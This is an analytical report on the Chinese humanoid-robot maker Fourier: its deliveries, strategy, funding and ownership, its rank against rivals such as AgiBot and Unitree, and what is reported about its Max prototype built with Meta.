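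The newest figure comes from a May 2026 profile by Datayuan, which said Fourier had launched the GR-2 in 2024 and had delivered more than 100 units. It is unclear whether this counts only GR-2s, which would bring the company's total to over 200 humanoids, or all models, which would mean the public figure had not changed in a year. The second reading seems more likely, because the profile also repeats other old company figures. Both totals are far below the 40,000 or more humanoids that Chinese companies shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai.

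Some of the humanoids Fourier has delivered may not have been sold. Phoenix Tech's *傅利叶融资困局* (2026) quotes unnamed people in the industry who said Fourier had supplied a few sample robots to Meta and to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. They said Fourier had spent its own money to win famous customers and was unlikely to get steady income from them. These sources could be wrong or have a grudge, but if they are right, customers may not have paid full price for all the delivered robots. It would also help to know how many are still in use.

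Fourier often says it serves more than 2,000 institutions in over 40 countries. Readers can easily mistake this for a count of humanoid customers. Gasgoo's *Fourier, GigaAI Forge Strategic Partnership* (2026), for example, gives the figure right after a list of products that begins with the GRx humanoids.

The figure of 2,000 institutions covers Fourier's whole business, and most of them must be rehabilitation customers, since Fourier was already using the figure when it launched the GR-1. Even if 100 humanoids had each gone to a different institution, they would account for only 5% of the total. Datayuan's separate count for RehabHub, more than 300 hospital departments in China, is more informative because it covers a single product line.

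### The "1+3+X" strategy

Early in 2026 Gu set out a plan he called "1+3+X" for the uses Fourier would concentrate on. The 1 is care and companionship, which Fourier develops itself. The 3 are industry, research and guiding visitors, where partners develop the uses and Fourier supplies the robots. The X presumably covers anything else that partners think of.

The plan makes sense for a company with few robots in use. Robots that fit car parts and robots that lead stroke patients through exercises might share the same arms, but they need different training data, safety checks and sales staff. Fourier has sold to hospitals for a decade and knows their therapists. It lacks that advantage in car factories, but a partner there might already know which jobs are worth automating and how fast the robot has to work.

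The weakness is that Fourier has kept care for itself, where its humanoids have achieved the least, and leaves research, where people have used them most, to partners. It has a favourable starting position in care and a trial in Malaysia, but it still has to find out what a humanoid can do for a patient that a cheaper rehabilitation machine or a tablet can't.

### What GigaAI supplies

Fourier's agreement with GigaAI, a Chinese AI company, is an example of how it works with partners. When the companies announced it in July 2026, Gasgoo reported that Fourier would provide the robots, their core components, software tools for deploying them and access to places where people might use them. GigaAI would provide the AI models that control the robots' movements and data-processing tools.

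GigaAI's contribution includes vision-language-action models and "WA" models, probably short for world-action. A world-action model determines the robot's movements and predicts how the scene will change. If a cup is near the edge of a table, for example, the model could predict that reaching from one side would knock it off, and the robot could reach from the other side.

GigaAI's model would plan the hand's path, and Fourier's control software would drive the motors and keep the robot balanced. This resembles the division between brain and body that Gu described in 2023.

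The division is now less clear. Li describes the semantic mapping in the "Embodied Home" as Fourier's own technology, so the company now makes part of the brain too. The GigaAI agreement covers manufacturing, services, education, training, research and healthcare, which overlaps with the care work that "1+3+X" reserves for Fourier. The two companies may have to decide which of them leads when a hospital wants a humanoid.

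Fourier and GigaAI want their joint software to run on various robots, and GigaAI has its own robot line, called Maker. If the software succeeds, a factory could run it on a cheaper robot from another manufacturer. Fourier would then have to compete on the quality and price of its machines and on how quickly it could repair them.

Gasgoo's report on the agreement mentions no customer, number of robots, payment or deadline. The companies hope for "large-scale rollout", but so far the agreement is a plan to develop products together.

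## Funding, owners and valuation

Fourier does not seem to have published its revenue, profit or loss. The most reliable figures on its finances come from Runyang Technology (润阳科技), a Shenzhen-listed foam manufacturer. Runyang said in a filing on 27 June 2025 that its board had approved paying 300 million yuan for about 3.5% of Fourier. The deal valued Fourier at 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion at the time, before the investment. Fourier has since become a joint-stock company, a normal step before a stock market listing, but there is no sign that it has applied for one.

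### The funding rounds

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead or named investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no date given | — | Unknown | IDG Capital | Lucia |
| By mid-2020 | Two rounds | Nearly 100 million yuan in total | — | KrASIA |
| Before 2022 | — | Unknown | Qianhai Fund of Funds | Sacra |
| January 2022 | Series D | 400 million yuan | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 (lead), Prosperity7, Vision Plus Capital | Lucia, Sacra |
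| January 2025 | Series E | Nearly 800 million yuan | No lead named; Shanghai state-linked funds, Prosperity7, Junshan Capital | Phoenix Tech, Sacra |
| August 2025 | "E3" or "Series E+" | 300 million yuan | Runyang | Runyang's filing, Sacra |

The known amounts add up to about 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly $225 million. Sacra puts the total at about $246 million, so the table may be missing some smaller sums. Nobody seems to have announced a new round in 2026.

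Prosperity7 is the venture fund of Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Lucia reports that Prosperity7 said the Series D was the largest single round in Fourier's field at the time. IDG Capital also invested in Fourier, but no shareholder in Runyang's 2025 list has IDG in its name. IDG may have sold its shares or hold them through a fund with a different name.

### What the 8 billion yuan valuation means

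A pre-money valuation is what investors agree a company is worth before they add their own money. If investors put 0.8 billion yuan, about the size of the Series E, into a company worth 8 billion, the sums are:

8 billion + 0.8 billion = 8.8 billion yuan

0.8 billion ÷ 8.8 billion ≈ 9%

The company is worth 8.8 billion yuan afterwards, and the new investors own about 9% of it.

The January 2025 investors probably paid a little less than this example implies. The 8 billion yuan figure comes from Runyang's deal, about five months later. Everyone in the Series E probably paid about the same price per share, which would make Fourier worth about 7.2 billion yuan before the January money and 8 billion after it. If Fourier had already been worth 8.8 billion yuan in January, Runyang would have bought in at a discount.

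The shareholder list fits that explanation. Four Shanghai funds that Sacra names as Series E investors held 9.3% of Fourier before Runyang invested. At Runyang's price, those shares would have cost about 750 million yuan, close to the size of the January round. The match isn't proof, because Prosperity7 and Junshan Capital also took part and some of the Shanghai funds may have bought shares earlier.

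The filing gives Runyang's stake as 3.506%, slightly less than the 3.6% obtained by dividing 300 million yuan by 8.3 billion, because Fourier was also issuing new shares, equal to 3% of the company, to a partnership for its staff. With those shares included, Fourier is worth about 8.56 billion yuan at Runyang's price. A valuation somewhat above 8 billion could therefore refer to the same deal.

The other published valuation is much lower, at $300 million to $500 million, or about 2.2 to 3.6 billion yuan. The Wire China attributes this range to the Chinese financial magazine Caixin but doesn't link it to a particular deal or date. It may be a few years old, from before the Series E.

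The 8 billion figure is better because it has a traceable source. Runyang's first notice, from May 2025, gives the same valuation, and Runyang's directors vouched for the accuracy of both documents. But they vouched for the terms of the deal, and another investor might have refused to pay that price.

### Runyang's protection if things go wrong

Runyang also negotiated the right to make Fourier, the founding shareholders or both buy back its shares in certain circumstances, which makes them safer than ordinary shares. The price would be either Runyang's share of Fourier's net assets or its original investment plus 8% compound annual interest and any unpaid dividends, whichever is higher. The second amount would be about 378 million yuan after three years and about 441 million after five.

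The filing does not list the circumstances that would trigger Runyang's buyback right. In Chinese venture deals, a common trigger is the company's failure to go public by an agreed date. Runyang would be paid ahead of investors from earlier rounds, which suggests that some of them have buyback rights too. Many such claims at once could be a serious problem for Fourier and for Gu personally.

Runyang is also protected against a fall in the share price. If Fourier sells new shares at a lower price, Runyang's purchase price drops to match, an arrangement investors call a full ratchet. If a later investor paid half Runyang's price, Runyang's 300 million yuan would entitle it to twice as many shares, and its stake would rise to about 6.8% before counting the new investor's shares. The other shareholders' stakes would shrink, so they have a strong reason to avoid a round at a lower valuation.

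These terms also mean that the 8 billion yuan valuation overstates Fourier's value, because it applies the price of Runyang's protected shares to every share, including those with weaker rights or none. However, the buyback promise depends on Fourier's and the founders' ability to pay, which would be weakest if the company were failing. It is also unclear whether the terms still applied after Fourier became a joint-stock company.

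### Who owns Fourier

The table groups the shareholders listed in Runyang's filing as they would stand after Runyang's investment. The filing lists the investors that can nominate directors, but some of the grouping is based on the funds' names.

| Shareholder | Stake | Directors it can nominate |
|---|---|---|
| Gu Jie, directly | 10.8% | Founding shareholders nominate 6 of 11 |
| Four partnerships, probably for founders and staff | 21.4% | — |
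| New staff share partnership | 3.0% | — |
| SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | 9.5% | 1 |
| Prosperity7 | 9.3% | 1 |
| A Shenzhen fund for small and medium-sized companies | 5.7% | 1 |
| Vision Plus Capital, through two funds | 4.2% | 1 |
| Wuxi Baiaoji, an investment partnership | 3.5% | 1 |
| Five Shanghai funds that appear to be state-linked | 10.6% | — |
| Runyang | 3.5% | — |
| Others, including Sequoia China with 3.9% | 18.7% | — |

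Gu directly holds only about a ninth of the shares, but the founding shareholders can choose a majority of the board. The four partnerships probably strengthen his position. Three have names that refer to Pascal, Fibonacci and Oppenheim, and the fourth's name sounds like Fourier's in Chinese. The new staff partnership is named after Leibniz, so these four probably hold shares for insiders too.

Fourier's sources of new funding have changed more than its ownership. SoftBank led the 2022 round, whereas most of the named investors in January 2025 were Shanghai funds, and Runyang, an industrial company, invested that summer. After Runyang's deal, SoftBank and Prosperity7 together still held almost 19%, nearly twice the Shanghai funds' combined stake. Each also had a board seat, while the filing lists none for the Shanghai funds. Prosperity7 had also invested again in the Series E, according to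 Sacra.

SoftBank has made a good return on paper. At Runyang's price, its shares would be worth about 810 million yuan, more than twice the total raised in the Series D.

### What the newer investors may want

The Shanghai funds probably want more than a financial return. Two are named after Zhangjiang, Fourier's home district, and local governments in China often invest to attract jobs and factories. Fourier employed more than 600 people in mid-2025 and had taken on 12 major research projects for Shanghai and six national ones, according to Runyang's filing. Local backing could help Fourier win more of this work and place robots in public hospitals.

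A state-linked shareholder might press Fourier to keep production in Shanghai when another site would be cheaper. Some American customers may also be wary of buying robots with cameras and microphones from a company partly owned by Chinese public funds. This wariness would matter more if Fourier's work with Meta led to larger orders.

Runyang, which mainly makes polyethylene foam, much of it for vinyl flooring, said investing in Fourier would help it find new uses for its materials. Humanoids are a plausible use, since Fourier's GR-3 has foam padding, though neither company seems to have said whether Runyang supplies it.

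Runyang (润阳科技) is much too small to keep financing a humanoid company, so if Fourier needs another billion yuan, it will have to raise most of it elsewhere. Runyang's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 192 million yuan and a net profit of only 3 million for the six months to June 2026. Runyang also had 270 million yuan in short-term loans. Its investment in Fourier equalled about a quarter of its net assets, so a large loss on the stake would hurt Runyang badly.

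### Revenue, profit and the reported cash problem

Neither Runyang's 2025 filing nor its half-year report gives Fourier's revenue, profit or loss. A shareholder with 3.5% doesn't normally have to include the company's results in its own accounts, and Runyang records the shares as an asset. Runyang has probably seen Fourier's accounts, because its May 2025 notice said the final terms would depend on due diligence and an audit.

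The half-year report confirms that Runyang owns shares in Fourier. It lists 310 million yuan of investments in three unlisted companies, including Fourier. Runyang values all three at what it paid, on the grounds that it had found no major change in their circumstances. The Fourier shares therefore presumably account for 300 million yuan of the total.

That unchanged value is weak evidence that Fourier was still worth 8 billion yuan in 2026. Runyang didn't report a new valuation based on Fourier's sales or cash, and no auditor had checked the half-year accounts. The price paid by a new investor or a buyer of existing shares would be much better evidence.

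Sacra says Fourier relies on income from rehabilitation robots to fund its humanoid research. This is plausible, since the company has sold rehabilitation robots for much longer than humanoids and in much larger numbers. But Sacra gives no revenue for either business, so it is impossible to tell whether the rehabilitation robots make a profit, let alone enough to pay for the humanoids.

An unnamed person close to Fourier told Phoenix Tech in November 2026 that the company was under considerable financial pressure and had cut some of its research and development staff. The article doesn't give the number of layoffs or the amount of cash the company had left.

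If Fourier had by then spent all of the roughly 1.1 billion yuan it raised in 2025, its spending would have exceeded its income by about 50 million yuan a month. That would be a lot for a company with about 600 employees, even one building expensive prototypes. Fourier may instead have still had cash but been worried about raising more, or about investors asking for their money back. It has not published its cash balance or monthly spending, which would settle the question.

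### Steps towards a stock market listing

Fourier has taken one clear step towards a listing by converting from a limited company to a joint-stock company (股份有限公司), whose capital is divided into shares of equal value. Its legal name still described it as a limited company in June 2025, but by August 2026 Runyang's half-year report called it a joint-stock company. Mainland companies normally make this change before listing in either mainland China or Hong Kong, so it doesn't show which market Fourier prefers.

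The conversion matches an investor's statement to Phoenix Tech that Fourier had originally planned to complete it before a route to a listing opened up. The person close to the company said investment firms and early shareholders were all waiting for a listing so they could cash in. Many venture funds must return money to their own investors after a fixed number of years, and SoftBank had held its shares for almost five years.

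Fourier does not seem to have begun "tutoring", which would be the next public step toward a mainland listing. In tutoring, an investment bank prepares the company and registers the process with the securities regulator. A September 2026 article in 金融界 named eight robot companies that had announced plans to list or begun the process, but not Fourier. This is only weak evidence, because the article said there were at least eight such companies and carried a notice that AI had generated it.

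A listing may also have become harder. In October 2026, 中金在线's *机器人IPO，门槛提高了* reported that regulators had moved to tighten listing requirements for robot companies. If the new standard depends on sales, Fourier's hospital business could help it, because some younger humanoid makers have no comparable product. Its humanoids would help less, because it has reported delivering few of them.

To list its shares, Fourier would have to publish a prospectus with audited accounts showing its revenue, any losses and its remaining cash. The accounts might also show how much of its income comes from humanoids, which Fourier has never disclosed.

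## Fourier's rank among China's humanoid makers

Fourier is a small producer among China's humanoid makers. Four research firms ranked the leading makers for the first half of 2026, and none of their published lists includes Fourier. The London research firm Omdia placed it sixth in the world for 2025, with only about 2% of shipments, or roughly 260 robots. AgiBot, in first place, shipped 20 times as many. Fourier's sixth place is doubtful, because a Chinese industry alliance named nine companies that each shipped more than 500 humanoids that year, and Fourier was not one of them.

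### Counts for the first half of 2026

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) has the most detailed ranking. It counts just over 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide between January and June. AgiBot, which like Fourier is based in Shanghai, shipped about 9,700, and Unitree, from Hangzhou, shipped more than 7,000. Galbot followed with just over 1,100, UBTech with roughly 1,000 and Leju with 650. Fourier is not among these five companies, which together had 86% of the market. All the other makers combined shipped about 3,100 robots.

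If those figures are right, Fourier shipped no more than 650 robots. A 2% market share would mean it shipped about 440 in six months, well above its estimated total for all of 2025. Fourier has not published a figure that would show whether it shipped that many.

Smart Analytics Global (SAG) lists the same five companies in the same order, according to 钛媒体's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%*. Leju's 3% share of SAG's total is about 570 robots. Yicai's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成* (2026) names Booster, UBTech, Galbot and Leju as the main companies behind AgiBot and Unitree in the research firm IDC's count, so Fourier was probably seventh or lower. 证券市场周刊's *具身智能赛道IPO变奏* (2026) reports that Frost & Sullivan's top five by revenue are the same companies as Counterpoint's.

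The firms disagree much more about the size of the market. Securities Times' *弗若斯特沙利文调研* (2026) puts Frost & Sullivan's half-year total at 36,000 robots, nearly twice SAG's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that the China Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, an industry group, counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Another Yicai article put the Chinese total at 40,000 or more.

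| Who counted | Humanoids in 2025 | Humanoids in first half of 2026 | Fourier's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000, later about 15,000 | — | Sixth in 2025 |
| SAG | — | 19,100 | Not in the top five |
| Counterpoint | — | Over 22,000 | Not in the top five |
| IDC | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | Not among the six makers named for 2026 |
| Industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | About 20,000 | Over 30,000 | Not among the nine makers named for 2025 |
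| Frost & Sullivan | 35,000 | 36,000 | Not in the top five by revenue |

### How firm was sixth place in 2025?

Omdia's count, published in January 2026, put the number of humanoid robots shipped in 2025 at roughly 13,000. AgiBot shipped 5,168 of them (Ngo, 2026), Unitree 4,200 and UBTech 1,000, while Leju, EngineAI, Fourier and three American makers shipped between 150 and 500 each (CGTN, 2026). In the table that Robotics and Automation News published, Leju has 4% of the market, EngineAI 3% and Fourier 2%.

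A share of 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5% before rounding:

0.02 × 13,000 = 260 robots

0.015 × 13,000 = 195 robots

0.025 × 13,000 = 325 robots

EngineAI's 3% share could mean anywhere from 325 to 455 robots, so it could have beaten Fourier by a handful of robots or by 260. The American company Figure AI also had a 2% share, the same as Fourier's. The companies in fourth to ninth place were all within 350 robots of each other, and a single order for 100 could have moved one up or down the list.

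Fourier is much further behind the leaders. AgiBot shipped an average of about 14 robots a day, so it would have matched Fourier's shipments for the year in 18 days. Unitree would have needed about 23 days.

Omdia has since raised its estimate of total 2025 shipments to about 15,000, according to IT之家's *Omdia：人形机器人2031年出货量超112万台* (2026). If its estimate for Fourier stayed the same, Fourier's share is now about 1.7%. The 2,000 extra robots are nearly eight times Fourier's estimated shipments, so they could have changed the ranking below third place.

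The industry alliance's count casts more doubt on Fourier's ranking. CNMRA reports that Unitree and AgiBot each shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and Leju over 2,000. Galbot, UBTech, Booster and Noetix each shipped over 1,000, and EngineAI and Robotera each shipped over 500. If Fourier shipped about 260, it ranked tenth at best.

The two counts can't both be right if they cover the same kinds of robot. Omdia's published list doesn't name Galbot, Booster, Noetix or Robotera, and it gives "others" only 10% of the market, or about 1,300 robots. The alliance counts more than 3,500 from those four companies. Omdia may have missed many of these robots or left them out on purpose, but Fourier would rank below sixth if they were counted.

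Omdia also appears to have undercounted shipments by a company it did list. Unitree said in its prospectus that it shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, not counting wheeled ones, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. That is at least 1,300 more than Omdia's estimate, a gap five times Fourier's total.

### What the counts include

Most of the robots in these counts are not full-size humanoids like Fourier's GR series. AgiBot's humanoids include full-size, half-size and wheeled models. RoboticsTomorrow's *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios* (2026), which presents IDC's results from AgiBot's point of view, says only 1,300 of the company's 5,200 robots in 2025 were full-size, though that was still the most of any maker. If all of Fourier's 260 robots were full-size, AgiBot led it by five to one in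 that class, compared with twenty to one overall. Some of the 260 were probably the smaller N1, so the full-size gap may be wider.

Which small robots are counted matters even more for UBTech. Omdia credits it with 1,000 humanoids in 2025, while Frost & Sullivan credits it with 13,838, which brought in 870 million yuan. That is about 63,000 yuan each, far too little for a full-size factory robot, so most of them were probably small and cheap. Frost & Sullivan's worldwide figures for the first half of 2026 imply an average of $15,000 per robot. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the same period as over $740 million for nearly 25,000 robots, or about $30,000 each.

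Many humanoid makers are private and publish no audited shipment figures, so research firms have to estimate them. IDC says its team in China tracks about 90% of humanoid shipments. That coverage is good for measuring the market but less helpful for ranking small companies, because a tenth of IDC's 2025 total is 1,800 robots, about seven times what Omdia attributed to Fourier.

A shipment also doesn't prove that anyone is using the robot. One of Unitree's five largest customers in 2025, Beijing Chaoyuan, is a teaching-equipment dealer that buys robots to resell. Shipment counts could also include demonstration units and free samples, perhaps even the samples Fourier reportedly supplied.

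Few of the robots were doing productive work. Frost & Sullivan found that about 700 of the 35,000 humanoids sold in 2025 were for production, as were 1,200 of the 36,000 sold in the next six months. According to IDC, research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres accounted for 83.8% of shipments in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026. Fourier's lack of a well-documented customer that depends on its humanoids is therefore common in the industry.

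### The dispute over data-collection centres

Chinese local governments have paid for many data-collection centres, where people use robots to record training examples for AI models. IDC described the centres as an important outlet for humanoids in 2026. In November, 证券市场周刊 reported that the chief executive of Mech-Mind, another Chinese robotics company, had accused some firms of creating revenue through deals with related parties, including data-collection centres and rental companies.

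Suppose an investment fund puts 100 million yuan into a robot maker, and a centre that the fund owns then buys 40 million yuan of robots from that maker. The maker can report the shipments and the revenue, but that revenue comes from its own shareholder. Even if the centre needs the robots, the purchase is little evidence of whether an unconnected customer would pay the same price, and the orders could stop once the centre is full or the public money runs out.

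There is no sign that the dispute concerns Fourier. The disputed sales affect Fourier's standing only by making the whole market look bigger. If they made up a quarter of Omdia's 13,000 robots and none were Fourier's, its share would be 2.7% of the remaining robots instead of 2% of the total.

Frost & Sullivan's revenue figures exclude related-party deals that don't reflect outside demand, according to 财经网's *沙利文报告看人形机器人* (2026). Its unit totals are still higher than the other research firms'. Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain more of the disagreement than questionable sales do.

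### How Fourier compares with its rivals

The table combines company filings, press reports and a comparison of Chinese makers by Aichi Prefecture (2026), a regional government in Japan. Revenue figures cover each company's whole business.

| Maker | Humanoids shipped in 2025 | 2025 revenue | Main customers or uses | Capital and stock listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 1.05 billion yuan | Performances, services, industry | Valued above 10 billion yuan in 2025; seeking a Hong Kong listing |
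| Unitree | 4,200 (Omdia), over 5,500 (prospectus) | 1.70 billion yuan | Research, education, consumers | Listed in Shanghai in August 2026 |
| UBTech | 1,000 (Omdia), 13,838 (Frost & Sullivan) | 2.0 billion yuan | Car and electronics factories | Listed in Hong Kong since December 2023 |
| Leju | About 520 (Omdia), over 2,000 (alliance) | 258 million yuan | Data collection, industry | Has applied to list in Shenzhen |
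| LimX | — | — | Commercial services, research | Valued at 15 billion yuan in July 2026; preparing to list |
| Fourier | About 260 (Omdia) | Not published | Research; trials in care, banking and industry | Valued at 8 billion yuan in 2025; no listing application known |

Unitree is the most successful commercially. Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026) gives its gross margin as 60%. Its net profit for 2025 was 278 million yuan, or 591 million without one-off items. It also sells robot dogs, which brought in 700 million yuan, about 41% of its revenue.

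Dividing the other 1 billion yuan among 5,500 humanoids puts Unitree's average price at no more than about 180,000 yuan, and less if any of the money came from parts or services. AgiBot's revenue works out to at most about 200,000 yuan per robot. Fourier's GR-3 has an unofficial price of $80,000, or about 550,000 yuan. These aren't prices for equivalent machines, because both rivals sell many smaller robots. But even at Fourier's higher price, 260 robots would bring in only about 140 million yuan, a twelfth of Unitree's total revenue.

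Unitree's listing widened its lead over Fourier in capital. In August 2026 the company sold 10% of its shares at 150.80 yuan each and raised about 6.1 billion yuan, nearly four times Fourier's total known funding. The offer price valued Unitree at about 61 billion yuan. By 28 October the shares had reached 695.90 yuan, which made Unitree worth about 280 billion yuan, or 35 times Fourier's 2025 valuation.

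That price may not last. Unitree's revenue rose 70% in the third quarter, but its net profit fell 17%. Leju's accounts are a better guide to what a smaller maker might have to disclose. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but it lost 70 million yuan, and its gross margin fell from 50% in 2023 to 41%. It doesn't expect to make a profit before 2028. Rankings also vary by source. Leju's prospectus cites two sources that place it third in the world and two that place it fourth.

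EngineAI, the Chinese company closest to Fourier in Omdia's ranking, plans to increase production. So does UBTech, which raised its 2026 target for Walker S factory robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

LimX may be the most worrying rival for Fourier because it also wants to build robots that serve people. Its founder, Zhang Wei, expects humanoids to enter homes eventually and has chosen to start with commercial services rather than factories. 周 (2026), in *融资4亿美金，深圳具身顶流快IPO了*, reports that LimX raised almost $400 million in half a year, compared with the roughly $225 million Fourier is known to have raised since it was founded. LimX claims thousands of orders, more than half from abroad. But it had delivered only the first few hundred robots by July 2026, and the orders include models with two legs and no arms, so its lead in humanoids is unclear.

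Other companies have also overtaken Fourier in attracting investment. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports that China's embodied AI companies, which develop AI-powered robots, raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. By then, 22 of them were valued above 10 billion yuan, including four above 20 billion. Fourier's valuation of 8 billion yuan dates from mid-2025, before most of that boom, so a new investor might value it more highly. But Fourier doesn't seem to have raised any money in 2026, even though investors were unusually willing to fund companies like it.

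### Is care a good place to specialise?

Fourier can't compete with AgiBot or Unitree on volume. TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that the two would account for nearly 80% of China's shipments for the year. They already had about three-quarters of the world market in Counterpoint's half-year count. IDC analyst Li Junlan told CGTN (2026) that "smaller companies need to focus on specific applications". Care is the obvious choice for Fourier because of its hospital business.

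Omdia's latest forecast gives this strategy some support. It expects humanoids to enter medical use gradually from 2027 and medical shipments to exceed 39,000 in 2031. If Fourier won a tenth of those, it would ship about 3,900 robots that year, 15 times its estimated total for 2025. Omdia also thinks medical customers could justify paying for dexterous hands with many sensors, while some other buyers will prefer simple grippers. That would suit Fourier, which sells fairly expensive robots and already offers a hand with touch sensors as an option.

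Such forecasts are very uncertain. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) predicted shipments of 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and by September the firm had raised that to over 750,000. Omdia's medical figure is only about 3.5% of the 1.12 million humanoids it expects in 2031. Consumer uses such as entertainment and housework make up less than 1% of the market now, and Omdia expects little change for several years because home robots have to be reliable and cheap. Fourier's plan to move from hospitals into homes could therefore take a long time.

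Exports could help Fourier, but less so in the United States, which banned imports of new Chinese humanoid models in July 2026, according to 芯智讯's *中国厂商拿下全球97%人形机器人市场，智元超宇树居第一* (2026). CNMRA's figures suggest that North America took about 9% of Chinese makers' humanoids in 2025. The ban makes customers elsewhere more valuable, such as PERKESO, the Malaysian agency testing a Fourier humanoid, although rivals will look for buyers in the same countries.

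Fourier has clearly fallen behind in volume and capital. Its position in care is harder to judge, because hardly any companies have sold humanoids for that purpose yet. Its experience with hospitals is an advantage that rivals can't gain just by making more robots. But a company with thousands of robots in use could learn faster how they break down, buy parts more cheaply and partner with a hospital supplier. UBTech has already started a separate brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home.

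Timing is the biggest weakness in Fourier's strategy. The medical market may barely exist before 2027, and analysts cited by 证券市场周刊 expect the first wave of failures among robot companies within two or three years. Given its reported financial pressure, Fourier would probably have to raise more money before humanoids for care brought in much revenue.

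## What is known about Max, the prototype built with Meta

Max is a humanoid about 1.5 metres tall that Meta and Fourier reportedly built in three months in mid-2026. Meta has acknowledged working with Fourier on prototypes for research and says it has no plan to sell them. Nearly everything else about Max, including its size, its parts and how quickly it was built, comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to one news site. Neither company seems to have published any test results.

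### What the insiders described

The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*, published on 31 October 2026, cites people familiar with the project. Other outlets repeated the story within days but added little reporting, so the number of articles doesn't make it more reliable. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the account, according to AsiaOne's *Meta builds humanoid robot with Chinese startup Fourier, The Information says* (2026).

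The insiders said Max weighs about 48 kilograms and runs on a Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots. A screen on the face imitates human expressions, and there are two speakers in the chest. The five-fingered hands can pick up things like small bottles and toys.

According to 凤凰网's *Meta与中企傅利叶合作开发机器人* (2026), Meta and Fourier built Max on the hardware of Fourier's three earlier generations of humanoid. They changed the body's proportions, the head, the screen and the cameras, and added hands and a kind of shoe.

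The result is about the size of a 12- or 13-year-old child. Max is 14 centimetres shorter than the GR-3 and 23 kilograms lighter. Shrinking a GR-3 to Max's height in every dimension would bring its weight down to only about 54 kilograms:

71 kg × (1.50 ÷ 1.64)³ ≈ 54 kg

If the reported figures are right, Fourier and Meta therefore also removed some parts or used lighter ones. The lower weight would be useful in a home because Max would hit the floor with nearly 40% less energy than a GR-3 if it fell, assuming both robots have their centre of gravity halfway up.

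Li-Chen Miller, Meta's vice-president of product for robotics, reportedly spent almost two months at Fourier's Shanghai factory during the project. Such a long visit by a senior executive suggests that the two companies designed Max together, because Meta could have ordered a finished robot without sending anyone for more than a few days.

Some Meta employees saw Max display facial expressions and grasp objects at an internal robotics summit in late August. It is unclear whether it walked, how often it dropped things, or whether a hidden operator was controlling it. The showing is weaker evidence of Max's abilities than a public demonstration would be, because the audience worked for the company that had commissioned the robot.

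### What Meta wanted the robot to do

Meta reportedly wanted Max to recognise voices from five metres away and gestures from three, keep eye contact, and show people when it was, for example, listening or unsure. Lucia lists these as Meta's goals, and there is no published evidence that Max achieved them.

The five-metre target is harder than it sounds. A voice spreads out as it travels, so in open air it is 25 times weaker at five metres than at one, a drop of about 14 decibels:

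10 × log₁₀(5²) ≈ 14 dB

Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels at one metre, so it would reach the robot at about 46 decibels, which a television could easily drown out. Indoors, echoes keep the sound somewhat louder but blur the words. The robot's fans and motors are also much closer to its microphones than the person talking is.

Gestures are difficult to recognise because a hand looks small from three metres away. A camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of six metres at that distance, and an 18-centimetre hand fills 3% of it. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the hand would be about 58 pixels long, probably enough to tell a wave from a pointing finger. In the 224-pixel images that Nvidia's GR00T N1 used on the GR-1, it would be about seven pixels long. Max would therefore need a different vision system for gestures, or software that finds the person and enlarges that part of the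 image.

Eye contact and visible states are meant to help people predict what the robot will do. If somebody asks for "the cup" and there are two on the table, a robot that looks puzzled gives them a chance to say which one before it moves. This could prevent some mistakes, but only if the robot detects its own uncertainty, because otherwise its screen would show confidence even when it was picking the wrong cup.

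### What Meta and Fourier said

A Meta spokesperson told The Information that Meta, like the rest of the industry, buys parts that are hard to get in the United States. The spokesperson also said that the work with Fourier is for research and experimentation, and that Meta doesn't currently plan to sell these prototypes.

Fourier's CEO, Gu, told the business news outlet Yicai on 2 November that it was "not convenient to reply for now", according to 凤凰网's *Meta被曝联手中国企业开发人形机器人，傅利叶CEO回应* (2026). The company told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, and the Global Times that it would release any further information through official channels, but it had not done so by 4 November. Gu confirmed nothing, though a supplier with a confidentiality agreement would be expected to reply this way.

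The same 凤凰网 article said that Meta had not publicly confirmed the work either. But *Nem megnyugtató gondolat, hogy Zuckerberg a kínaiakkal csinál humanioid robotokat* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, said that Meta had confirmed it.

The Hungarian version is closer to the truth. A company can't say what its work with Fourier is for, or that it won't sell "these prototypes", unless the work and the prototypes exist. The remark about parts would also be odd if the partnership weren't real. The 凤凰网 article repeats that Max is mainly for internal research and experiments, without attributing this to Meta. Its writer may have worked from a summary that left out the spokesperson.

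The article was right in a narrow sense, because Meta answered a reporter's questions but made no announcement of its own. Liu and Tao avoided the problem by writing only that Fourier had not formally confirmed the collaboration.

However, Meta's answer does not confirm details such as Max's weight or how long it took to build. The table shows the source of each main claim.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
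| Meta works with Fourier on humanoid prototypes | Meta's spokesperson |
| The work is for research, with no current plan to sell the prototypes | Meta's spokesperson |
| Some parts are hard to get in the United States | Meta's spokesperson |
| Max's height, weight, computer, face and hands | Unnamed insiders |
| Three months to build it, with Miller in Shanghai for nearly two | Unnamed insiders |
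| The August showing and the start of Max 2 in September | Unnamed insiders |
| A consumer robot is the eventual goal | Unnamed insiders |
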